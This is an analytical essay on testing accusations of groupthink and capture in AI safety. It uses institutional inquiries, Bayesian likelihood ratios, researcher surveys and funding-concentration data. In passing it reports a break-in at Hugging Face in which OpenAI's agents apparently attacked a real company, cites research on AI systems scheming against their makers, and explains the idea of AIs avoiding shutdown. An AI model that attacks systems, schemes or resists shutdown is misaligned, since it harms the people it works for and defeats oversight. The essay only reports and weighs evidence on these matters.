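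The evaluators say that "many" staff were afraid to dissent but give no percentage. The closest figures come from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Survey Evidence*, a separate survey in early 2010 that 774 of 1,279 IMF economists answered. Of these, 62% said they had somewhat or very frequently felt that their own research had to align with the Fund's views. And 43% thought the Fund's research was closed to alternative perspectives and driven by policies chosen in advance, though only 25% of the Research Department thought so. (The survey's summary calls the 43% a majority.) The same office's *Area Department Survey of Staff* describes a poll that one department took of its own staff in October 2009. Just under half of the economists in that poll agreed that their ideas and opinions were "considered and listened to".

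These numbers look bad, but they don't measure fear. An institution can reasonably want papers published under its name to fit its positions. Everyone who answered already knew that the Fund had failed, which may have made them remember its culture as worse than it was. There are also no figures from a comparable institution that did better.

The most persuasive evidence comes from comparing how the IMF treated different countries. Its teams were blunter with emerging markets and smaller advanced countries than with large advanced ones. Their reviews of financial systems more consistently covered issues such as shortages of ready cash and plans for failing banks when the country was an emerging market. After the Asian crisis of the 1990s, the IMF started an exercise to spot vulnerable countries but left out the advanced economies, even though some board members wanted them included. The employer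 and the economic theories were the same throughout, but the IMF was gentler with the governments that had the most power over it.

One innocent explanation is that rich countries had better supervisors and had gone a long time without a serious crisis. But capture or fear would produce favouritism towards the powerful, and groupthink alone doesn't explain it. So the evaluators had their best evidence for capture or fear, even though they hedged that diagnosis.

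In a written response, IMF staff (2011) accepted most of the recommendations but objected that groupthink was "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that the Fund's economists had weighed contrarian views against a much larger body of mainstream evidence and judged wrongly. Most financial experts outside the Fund, from many countries and backgrounds, had missed the crisis too. The few people the evaluators credited with foresight were macroeconomists with doctorates from American or British universities, like the staff accused of groupthink.

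This is a good argument, even though the IMF's staff had an obvious interest in making it. If people outside a group make the same mistake as people inside it, the mistake is poor evidence that something is wrong with the group. Officials from member countries, who had missed the crisis themselves, also told the evaluators that the Fund had done no worse than others at foreseeing it. But the argument doesn't explain why the Fund went easier on its largest shareholders.

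### The New York Fed and the Covid-19 Inquiry

In 2009 the New York Fed, which supervises many of America's largest banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its performance before the financial crisis. Beim got unrestricted access on the condition that the results stay secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). He interviewed dozens of employees and concluded that the biggest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's culture. Examiners feared contradicting their bosses, who pushed them towards a consensus that weakened their findings.

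Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014) quotes the 27-page report, in which Beim wrote that "a number of people" believed supervisors had shown the banks "excessive deference". One supervisor called his own experience regulatory capture. The reported deference suggests capture rather than just bad meetings, because a demand for consensus alone might blunt any finding, whether it was too harsh or too lenient. Beim's evidence for the deference was mostly what employees believed, though they were better placed to know than any outsider.

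The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* argues for ending the Fed's role as a regulator. It faults Beim for treating capture as a management problem and neglecting its causes. Beim wanted the bank to hire expert examiners who would speak up, and to encourage them. If officials defer to banks because it serves their own interests, brave new hires may not change much. This is a reasonable criticism of his remedy, but it doesn't cast doubt on what the employees told him.

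The British inquiry had much greater powers, including the legal power to demand documents. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, drew on more than 18,000 relevant documents, more than 200 witness statements and testimony from 68 witnesses. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was designed for influenza. Scientific advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and faced little outside challenge. Ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and didn't question it enough. Hallett wrote that groupthink had often undermined the advice.

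Hallett called this a "systemic flaw" that affected officials, experts and ministers, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response*. She recommended "red teams" of outsiders to look for faults in emergency plans. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, the microbiologist Simon Clarke saw the finding as a symptom of wider problems in the British scientific establishment. Another scientist replied that researchers challenge each other all the time through peer review, but agreed that government planning needed something similar. The government's plan never went through peer review, so that process wouldn't have protected it.

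The finding has the same weakness as the IMF's. British advisers may well have suppressed each other's doubts, but people abroad who attended none of their meetings also wrongly believed in 2019 that Britain was among the world's best-prepared countries.

### What the investigators had that critics lack

Confidentiality matters because people who are afraid to disagree with their boss are usually also afraid to say so in public. The IMF memo *Staff Cooperation with the Independent Evaluation Office* requires staff to hand over relevant documents and accept interviews. They don't have to tell their supervisors, and the evaluators don't reveal who talked. The evaluators still can't see some material, such as legal advice and the top managers' confidential communications.

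Critics of AI safety mostly rely on evidence about jobs, grants, social media posts and friendships. They can't see an objection that someone raised in a meeting and then dropped, or a first draft that was harsher than the published report. Sometimes a leak, a lawsuit or a departing employee provides such a document, which gives outsiders the same kind of evidence that Beim and Hallett had. Outsiders can also copy the best part of the IMF evaluation without anyone's permission, by comparing how an organisation treats its friends in public with how it treats everyone else.

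Knowing the outcome can mislead even investigators with access, a weakness these three inquiries share with Janis's case studies. Any large organisation contains people who feel ignored, memos that nobody acted on and drafts softened by compromise. After a disaster, investigators find the ignored memo that was right without looking for the ones that were wrong. Lamdany and colleagues openly used hindsight because they wanted to draw lessons more than to assign blame. IMF staff cautioned that the lesson could be a bad one if it led the Fund to warn of crises that never came.

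To correct for this, the three inquiries would have had to study organisations that had the same culture but turned out to be right, and none of them did. Criticism written before the disaster is a partial substitute. In 1999 an external review of the IMF recommended hiring more people with outside experience, to counter insularity and conformity. Hindsight about the 2008 crisis couldn't have shaped that diagnosis, so it is stronger evidence than a similar one from 2011.

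Nobody yet knows whether AI safety's warnings are correct. People assume an answer when they treat the field's agreement as a mistake that needs a psychological explanation, or as simply correct and needing none. An accuser should instead describe the fault in terms that someone with the opposite view of AI would still recognise, such as colleagues punishing someone for voicing doubt, or somebody softening a finding for a friend.

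### How much a piece of evidence should move you

The predictions that each explanation makes are a start, but they don't tell anyone how far to change their mind when one of them comes true. For this, statisticians use the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. For capture, it is

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if there is capture) ÷ P(evidence, if there is no capture)

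A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for this purpose, however interesting it may be. Above 1 it favours capture, and below 1 it counts against it. The ratio multiplies the odds that one gave to capture before seeing the evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, therefore give a probability of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%.

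This example and its numbers are invented. A nonprofit tests the models of an AI lab where several of its staff used to work, and a journalist wants to know whether the lab has captured it. From her general knowledge of similar arrangements, she starts with odds of 1 to 4 that it has. She then learns that the two organisations have dense social ties. Next, she obtains an internal email showing that the nonprofit shelved a report because it would embarrass the lab. Finally, she finds that the nonprofit once published a damaging result about the lab, a connected party (one tied to the nonprofit by things like friendship or former employment).

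| Evidence | Probability if captured | Probability if not captured | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Dense social ties | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.26 | 21% |
| Documented suppression of a report | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 3.96 | 80% |
| Damaging finding published about the lab | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 1.48 | 60% |

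The ties are very weak evidence of capture, because almost every nonprofit in a small field would have them. Most captured nonprofits would never produce an email like this one, but honest nonprofits would do so much more rarely still, so the email is very strong evidence. The published finding then removes a good part of the suspicion. She should conclude that capture is somewhat more likely than not, which justifies investigating further but not yet printing the word "captured".

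Suppose that instead of the email, she has only a former employee's secondhand account that the nonprofit buried a report. People tell such stories about innocent organisations too, particularly unpopular ones. If the rumour is only twice as likely under capture as without it, the ratio falls from 15 to 2 and the final probability is about 17%, slightly lower than where she started.

Nobody has measured probabilities like these for real evaluators, so the 60% is no more exact than the guesses behind it. The arithmetic is useful because it shows which guess matters, here the 0.02 chance that an honest nonprofit would shelve such a report. If one in ten would, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit, the ratio for the email drops to 3 and the final probability to 23%. The journalist's best next step is therefore to find out how often honest evaluators hold reports back, and more evidence about who used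 to live with whom would barely help her.

The result also depends on where a reader starts. With the original ratios, a reader who began at even odds would end at 86%, and one who began at 1 to 19 would end at 24%. They would still disagree, but both should have become more suspicious, with their odds multiplied by about six. If the same evidence made one of them less suspicious, they would have to disagree about at least one of the ratios, and they could argue about that instead of each other's good faith.

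### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

We can multiply the ratios only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose a critic lists ten ties between two organisations and treats each as a separate clue with a ratio of 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 58, which raises the probability of capture from 20% to 94%. But once we know that people share a background, most of their other ties are unsurprising whether or not there is capture, so the ratios for those ties should be close to 1. The Stanford Review's long list of connections is persuasive mainly if one treats the connections as independent.

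Repeated reporting also makes one source look like several. PropertyCasualty360 and Common Dreams both carried the same investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, so someone who reads about Beim's report in both has one source. The IMF evaluators' crisis report cites the 2010 staff survey, so a critic who cites both as evidence of pressure to conform counts the same economists twice.

Evidence against capture can overlap as well. The nonprofit might have published its damaging finding only to repair its reputation after rumours of the buried report began to spread. A captured organisation would then be more likely to publish than the journalist first assumed. If she raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.60, the probability that the nonprofit is captured rises from 60% to 75%.

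The most common mistake is to leave out the bottom half of the ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be without capture. Someone who argues "If they were captured, they would all know each other, and they do" has considered only how likely the evidence is with capture. Estimating the other probability requires a *comparator*, a similar field, body or decision without the suspected fault. IMF staff asked for one when they pointed to all the outsiders who had also missed the crisis. The evaluators had one when they compared the Fund's treatment of large countries with its treatment of small ones. For AI safety, a comparator might be another young field with a few rich donors, or the same evaluator's reports on a lab where its staff have no friends.

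Publishing a damaging finding about a lab and not publishing one can't both be evidence that an evaluator is captured. Some accusers treat them that way, taking the absence of criticism as proof of capture and a damaging finding as an attempt to preserve the evaluator's credibility. In the invented example, a damaging finding has a ratio of 0.375, so the absence of one has a ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5. Before looking, the journalist can work out that a finding would take her from 20% to about 9%, and that its absence would take her to about 47%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the two results average exactly 20%, and such an average always equals the starting estimate. Anyone who would become more suspicious either way should have been more suspicious to begin with, or has misjudged a ratio.

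METR and Redwood published a report on the Hugging Face break-in, and The Stanford Review holds it against them. If they had kept quiet instead, a critic could easily have called them captured by OpenAI. An honest accuser decides beforehand whether publishing or silence would count in the organisation's favour. Defenders of AI safety have to follow the same rule. If they cite open arguments within the field as a sign of health, they can't also cite a lack of arguments as a sign that the evidence is overwhelming.

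How much an absence of evidence proves depends on how hard somebody looked and how likely they were to find evidence if it existed. In the example, only three in ten captured nonprofits would yield a document showing suppression, so finding none lowers the probability of capture only from 20% to 15%. It would fall much further if an investigator with Hallett's powers had searched and found nothing.

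### Motives and truth

If the journalist proves her case, she has shown that the nonprofit's claims are weaker evidence than she thought, at least when they suit the lab. She still doesn't know whether the lab's models are dangerous. Concluding that a claim is false because of its origin or its supporters' motives is the *genetic fallacy*.

Motives matter when we have to take somebody's word for something. If a lab would call its new model dangerous whether or not it was, because the warning attracts investors, its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1. We should ignore it and keep the estimate we had from the other evidence. The announcement would be evidence of safety only if the lab were more likely to issue warnings about harmless models than about dangerous ones. That is possible, since a lab might hide a real danger and advertise an imaginary one, but a critic who believes it needs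 an argument beyond the fact that the lab makes money from fear.

A speaker's motives matter much less when other people can check the claim. IMF staff wanted to defend their employer, but anyone can look up whether outside economists foresaw the crisis. David Sacks's politics and investments don't show that he is wrong about Anthropic, nor do Anthropic's commercial interests show that it is wrong about AI.

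The British planners show how separate the two questions are. Hallett found that groupthink had damaged their advice, and they were badly unprepared for the coronavirus that arrived. But she also called an influenza pandemic, the danger they had spent years worrying about, a significant risk.

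## Testing the range of published views

If AI safety's experts agree because of homophily, meaning the field attracted people who already shared certain beliefs, they should still argue freely about everything else. Groupthink should instead make them agree more in public than in private. Outsiders can check part of this using the experts' publications and survey answers.

A reviewer can start by listing the field's central claims separately. For AI safety, these might be that AI able to do almost any mental work could arrive within a few decades, that it might pursue goals its makers didn't intend, that it could then kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that this is likely enough to justify devoting careers to the problem now. For each claim, the reviewer can find the people who have published on it, including those who work in other fields or have left this one, sort their positions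 into categories chosen beforehand, and measure how widely the positions vary. The last step is to find evidence with a known date that bore on the claim, such as a surprising experiment, and check whether people changed their minds afterwards.

A simple measure of spread is the *effective number of positions*:

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

where each p is the share of people who hold one position. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. They add up to 0.46, and 1 ÷ 0.46 is about 2.2. So this field has three positions but is only about as varied as one split evenly between two. If 98% held one position and 1% held each of the others, the number would be 1.04.

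Whoever chooses the categories can change the result. Merging the two smaller camps lowers it from 2.2 to 1.9, while splitting the largest in half raises it to 3.6. The measure also ignores how far apart the positions are, so three degrees of alarm count the same as alarm, indifference and enthusiasm.

### Which diversity matters

The philosopher Boaz Miller asked in a 2013 paper, *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, when agreement among experts is good evidence that they know something. He proposed three conditions to rule out other explanations for the agreement, such as luck or a shared interest. The experts should be socially diverse, so that no single background or ideology could have led them all to the same answer. Several apparently independent lines of evidence should support the conclusion, as fossils, anatomy and genetics all support common descent. And the experts should mean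 roughly the same things by their terms and agree on what counts as evidence, because otherwise they may only seem to agree.

On this account, diversity helps when experts differ in whatever might have caused a shared mistake. A panel from twenty countries would do little to settle worries about a donor's influence if that donor paid every member. For AI safety, the useful differences are in discipline, employer, funder, politics and attachment to effective altruism.

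A field can also go wrong when nobody is biased. In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist uses the method that looks better to her, and updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. An unlucky early run can make the better method look worse. If everyone hears about it, they all drop that method, and nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake.

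Suppose ten doctors know that an old treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures either 55% or 45%, and they lean very slightly towards 55%, which is correct. Each gives it to ten patients. If all ten doctors pool their results, there is about a 13% chance that fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover, in which case they all abandon the better treatment for good. If the doctors instead form a ring, in which each hears only from her two neighbours, each sees just 30 results and her chance of being misled rises to 23%. But the chance that all ten are misled in that round is below 5%, and those who aren't will keep using the new treatment and may persuade their neighbours to return to it. Doctors in a ring are therefore less likely to abandon the better treatment for good, but they take longer to agree on it.

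Later work made this result look fragile. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that sparse networks helped mainly when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small samples and methods of nearly equal quality. In easier cases, dense networks were about as reliable and reached the answer sooner. AI safety has few researchers and little data on its biggest question, so it is probably closer to the hard cases. That makes Zollman's worry reasonable, though nobody has shown that it describes what happened in the field.

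### What AI researchers in general believe

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, so they are a useful comparison group. AI Impacts, a research group focused on existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster), has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. A quarter gave at least 25%.

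So substantial worry about AI extends well beyond the few hundred people whose friendships the critics have mapped. But the respondents disagreed about what to do. When asked which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than at present, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. The effective number of positions is almost exactly 3, the maximum for three categories.

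In a rival survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found calmer views among 4,260 researchers who answered in mid-2024. When asked for the "one thing" that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, an overlapping concern, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Most (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as oracles who can put a probability on extinction.

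The two results don't contradict each other, since a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about something that is already happening. But that would be a strange way to feel about a 10% chance of extinction. I suspect many people give such a number when asked for one and rarely think about it again. Each team also asked the question that suited its outlook, and in both surveys at most one in ten of the people invited answered. We can't tell from either survey whether worried people were more likely to reply.

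Opinion may have moved since then. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from June 2026, 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a catastrophe here could mean $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts usually see the group's answers before revising their own, so it is better at finding consensus than at measuring disagreement.

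Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, taken a month after Coxon's resignation. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop it. Both shares are higher than the 34% that AI Impacts found, but the questions and samples differ too much to establish a trend.

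National security experts are further outside the field. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of those surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had already reached or passed what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, supported the survey, so the result is less independent than it looks.

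### Disagreement inside AI safety

Fewer surveys separate safety researchers from everyone else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that we can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to act like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself.

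The safety researchers' views differed greatly from those of their colleagues. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. On the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

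Field also asked when we should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists. The academics' answers have an effective number of 3.3 out of a possible 4. Three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" and the rest all chose the same other answer, which gives an effective number of 1.6.

This apparent conformity is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Only ten safety researchers took part and, judging by the percentages, apparently eight answered this question. Small samples look artificially uniform, and eight academics picked at random would typically score only about 2.6. If one of the six safety researchers in the majority had answered "never", their group's score would have been 2.1. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey.

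Euan McLean got closer to what insiders think by interviewing 17 of them at length between March 2023 and February 2024. His *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and a field more divided than outsiders might infer. The table compares some of his counts with opinion elsewhere. His counts are minimums, since he didn't raise every topic with everyone.

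| Question | McLean's 17 AI safety experts | Wider opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause an existential catastrophe? | All at least partly accepted that it could | About half of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least 10% |
| Will misaligned AI take over? | 7 found this story plausible to some degree; 2 rejected it | In Field's sample, 35% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI |
| Would human-level AI resemble today's language models? | 7 roughly yes, 4 roughly no | In Field's sample, 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI |
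| Should people campaign for a pause? | 3 thought it harmful, 1 was in favour | AI Impacts' respondents split evenly between faster and slower |
| Has the field been too close to the labs? | 5 thought the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad; 3 called the field too cosy with them | Critics on the left and right say yes |

Some of this criticism was harsh. Daniel Filan compared the field's part in founding the three labs to climate activists founding the three biggest oil companies. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality. Alex Turner thought language models had weakened the old fear of a machine that takes every request literally, because they usually interpret requests as intended. All three let McLean publish their names.

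McLean deliberately picked people with varied opinions, so his sample probably exaggerates the field's range. However, nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and which represents the most pessimistic wing. The interviews fit the pattern expected from homophily. But McLean also noted that many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Either groupthink or a shortage of time could cause that gap between private and published opinion, so testing for suppressed dissent requires other evidence.

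### Whether people change their minds

The forecasts of AI researchers in general have changed with events. AI Impacts asks them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in 2022. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it fell to 2047 in the next survey and then to 2042, as Portfolio reports. Different people answered each time, but that can't easily explain a twelve-year drop in one year.

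The same survey also shows how loosely people hold these forecasts. When AI Impacts asked when all *occupations* would become automatable, the date was 2098, 56 years later than the answer to the other question, although the two questions sound nearly equivalent. Such a large shift from rewording a question is a poor sign for Miller's condition of shared standards, and it means that agreement on either date means little.

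The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has twice found that disagreement about AI risk persists after long discussion. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%.

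The two groups understood each other's arguments and mostly agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. They disagreed about how fast the world changes and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. Even the sceptics thought a terrible outcome from AI was fairly likely within the next thousand years. Both groups were stubborn, which counts against the idea that only the worried are closed to argument. It also means that little of the evidence available at the time could settle the disagreement, so failing to update was weaker evidence of closed-mindedness than it might seem.

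Field tried a quicker experiment, giving each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news story. None clearly changed respondents' opinions, which is unsurprising after a few minutes of reading.

He also found that the people least familiar with the field's concepts were the least worried. In his sample, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the term had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated. He suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, but the causation could equally run the other way, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

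A better test would look at how safety researchers respond to surprising evidence, both reassuring and alarming. Turner changed his mind about one threat when language models proved good at understanding requests. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Paul Christiano became more worried, saying he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Both seem to have responded to evidence, but two people can't show how the whole field responds. If safety researchers as a group became more worried when AI misbehaved but no less worried when it behaved unexpectedly well, that would be a reason for suspicion. Checking this would require asking the same people the same questions every year.

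### A wide range of numbers inside one frame

Defenders of the field can point to how widely its members' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary. A list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), compiled from secondary sources, gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, 46% for Christiano, 50% for Karnofsky and over 95% for Yudkowsky. Christiano and Karnofsky have both shared a home with Amodei, yet their figures are well above his, though the figures may refer to different disasters and dates.

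Critics reply that these people all assume the danger exists and disagree only about its size. The objection has some force. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths, and a 50% chance means four billion. Either would make AI the most important problem in the world, so someone who moved from one estimate to the other could still have reason to keep doing the same work. The difference matters much more for decisions such as whether to build the technology at all, on which Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree.

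Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They don't expect a sudden leap to a superintelligence beyond human control, and they prefer ordinary safeguards and resilience to policies designed for such a leap. They have also argued that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A sample limited to people willing to give a number would therefore leave out two of the field's best-known critics.

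Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary*, trace much of the dispute between AI safety and the older field of AI ethics to a similar question. Researchers in the ethics camp mostly consider out-of-control AI a negligible risk for the foreseeable future, and care more about discrimination and other present harms. They also criticise the safety camp as a cloistered group of highly educated white men. Bristow and colleagues stress that there are more than these two camps, and that people in both the safety and ethics camps want stronger regulation and distrust companies to police themselves.

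One can test for a shared frame by picking the premises that would change most people's work if they were false, and counting how often anyone disputes them in the field's own publications and meetings. McLean's interviewees disputed the takeover story and the value of a pause, and several criticized the field's reliance on abstract theory. None disputed that AI was an existential risk, because McLean had invited only people who at least partly accepted that it was.

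Every specialty selects people who think its subject matters, so a specialty's agreement about its own importance is weak evidence. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God or leaned that way, compared with about 15% of all the philosophers surveyed. The specialists know the arguments best, but few atheists would convert on hearing the figure, because believers are more likely to choose that specialty.

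Selection on this scale may affect views on AI too. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment by AI in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median AI researcher had said 5% in 2023. The questions were worded differently and AI had advanced in the meantime, but part of the gap surely comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

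### The charge of insularity

Eight of McLean's 17 experts called the field too insular, and four thought its members deferred too much to a few leaders. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the complaint is that safety researchers built a separate system for training, funding and publishing. Many post their work on LessWrong, the rationalists' online forum, where it gets quick discussion but often no formal peer review. David Krueger, an AI professor, found that one reason they gave for avoiding academic venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism came from inside the network.)

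There are decent reasons to work this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Peer review in computer science is also in bad shape, with overworked reviewers delegating their reviews to ChatGPT. But speed is a poor excuse for never consulting outsiders, particularly about a claim as serious as one about human extinction.

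The drawback of a close-knit field shows most clearly in its evidence. Transformer quotes researchers who examined claims that AI systems "scheme" against their makers. They warned that a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, had written most of the papers, creating a risk of "groupthink". Ten such papers would not be ten independent lines of evidence in Miller's sense. The break-in at Hugging Face is more independent evidence, because OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, which noticed and disclosed the attack. Even there, METR and Redwood supplied much of the outside analysis.

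Zollman's model suggests that insularity can both harm and help research. Inside AI safety, a striking result reaches nearly everyone within days, so the whole field could drop a good idea or chase a bad one. But a separate group can help AI research as a whole by continuing to test a possibility that the majority has dismissed. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics wrote off the study of existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Its early researchers might have given up on it if they had cared more about fitting in with other academics.

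## Testing funding: concentration, conditions and results

Those early researchers also needed funding, and few donors were willing to provide it. AI safety still depends on a handful of rich people. The number of funders, the conditions they set, and whether findings depend on who pays are separate questions, which critics conflate when they treat this dependence as near-proof of capture. Evidence that one couple pays for most of a field doesn't show what its researchers would have found with someone else's money.

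### How few sources

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the *Herfindahl index*:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...

where each s is one firm's share of the market or, here, one donor's share of the money. A single donor gives an index of 1, and ten equal donors give 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of donors, just as with the effective number of positions. For comparison, American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 0.18.

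MATS, a programme that trains people to do AI safety research, lists $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025 in its *Financial Transparency*. Coefficient Giving gave $15.5 million of this, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $4.6 million. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) gave $450,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000, and four smaller donors gave about $141,000 in total. The index depends heavily on who counts as a donor.

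| How donors are counted | Largest share | Herfindahl index | Effective number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the body that sent the money | 57% (National Philanthropic Trust) | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| By the donor MATS names | 74% (Coefficient) | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| With Coefficient and Good Ventures merged | 96% | 0.92 | 1.1 |

Coefficient's money reached MATS through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hold accounts for many donors. Treating them as the donors splits Coefficient's money in two and combines part of it with money from Jaan Tallinn's fund. The bottom row is the right one for questions about capture, because Moskovitz and Tuna fund both names it merges. It may overstate their share slightly, since Coefficient now takes money from others too. But the $300 million or more that Coefficient has raised from other donors, according to Transformer's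 *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, was for global health and wellbeing.

A year earlier MATS had received only about $6.2 million, 65% of it from Coefficient, and its effective number of donors was about 2.1. So it more than tripled its income by leaning harder on one source. (The drop may look sharper than it was. BERI handled MATS's finances before 2024, and some of the $1.5 million it sent that year may have been money it was already holding for MATS.)

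Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI's progress and tests what models can do, is in the same position. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations to the nonprofit of $70,000 or more since June 2022. Coefficient's grants, including one of $22.7 million in October 2026, total $47.8 million, or about 96% of the value of the donations with a stated amount.

The best recent estimate for the field as a whole comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers. Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, or 72% of the roughly $554 million from all the funders listed, and the index is 0.54. Many of these figures are guesses. The Coefficient figure covers only its public grants, and some money is counted twice because the funders give to one another. The list also omits governments and the labs' spending on their own safety teams. At least one entry seems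 too high. The bulletin lists $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorts the fund's 89 grants by subject, found that about $29 million of roughly $34 million, or 86%, went to AI.

These high numbers show how much damage one donor could do, but they are weak evidence of capture. A donor who backs a subject before anyone else starts out providing nearly all of its funding. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says that organisations like Redwood Research "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but it is probably true. Many respectable university laboratories would also score close to 1 on the index, because a single government agency pays for them. However, such agencies usually let panels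 of outside scientists choose what to fund, while a private donor can choose alone.

### What comes with the money

To find out what a donor has asked for, a reviewer should read the grant agreement and check whether the funder can see or change drafts, whether the researchers can publish whatever they find and say who paid, when the money runs out, and what the donor won't fund at all. Public lists of grants, including those of MATS and Epoch, usually give an amount, a date and perhaps a purpose, but almost none of these details.

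Epoch says it considers whether it will keep "full editorial independence over publishable outputs" when choosing partners. It also commits to disclosing any industry sponsorship of its research. That commitment matters because Epoch once signed a contract that prevented such disclosure.

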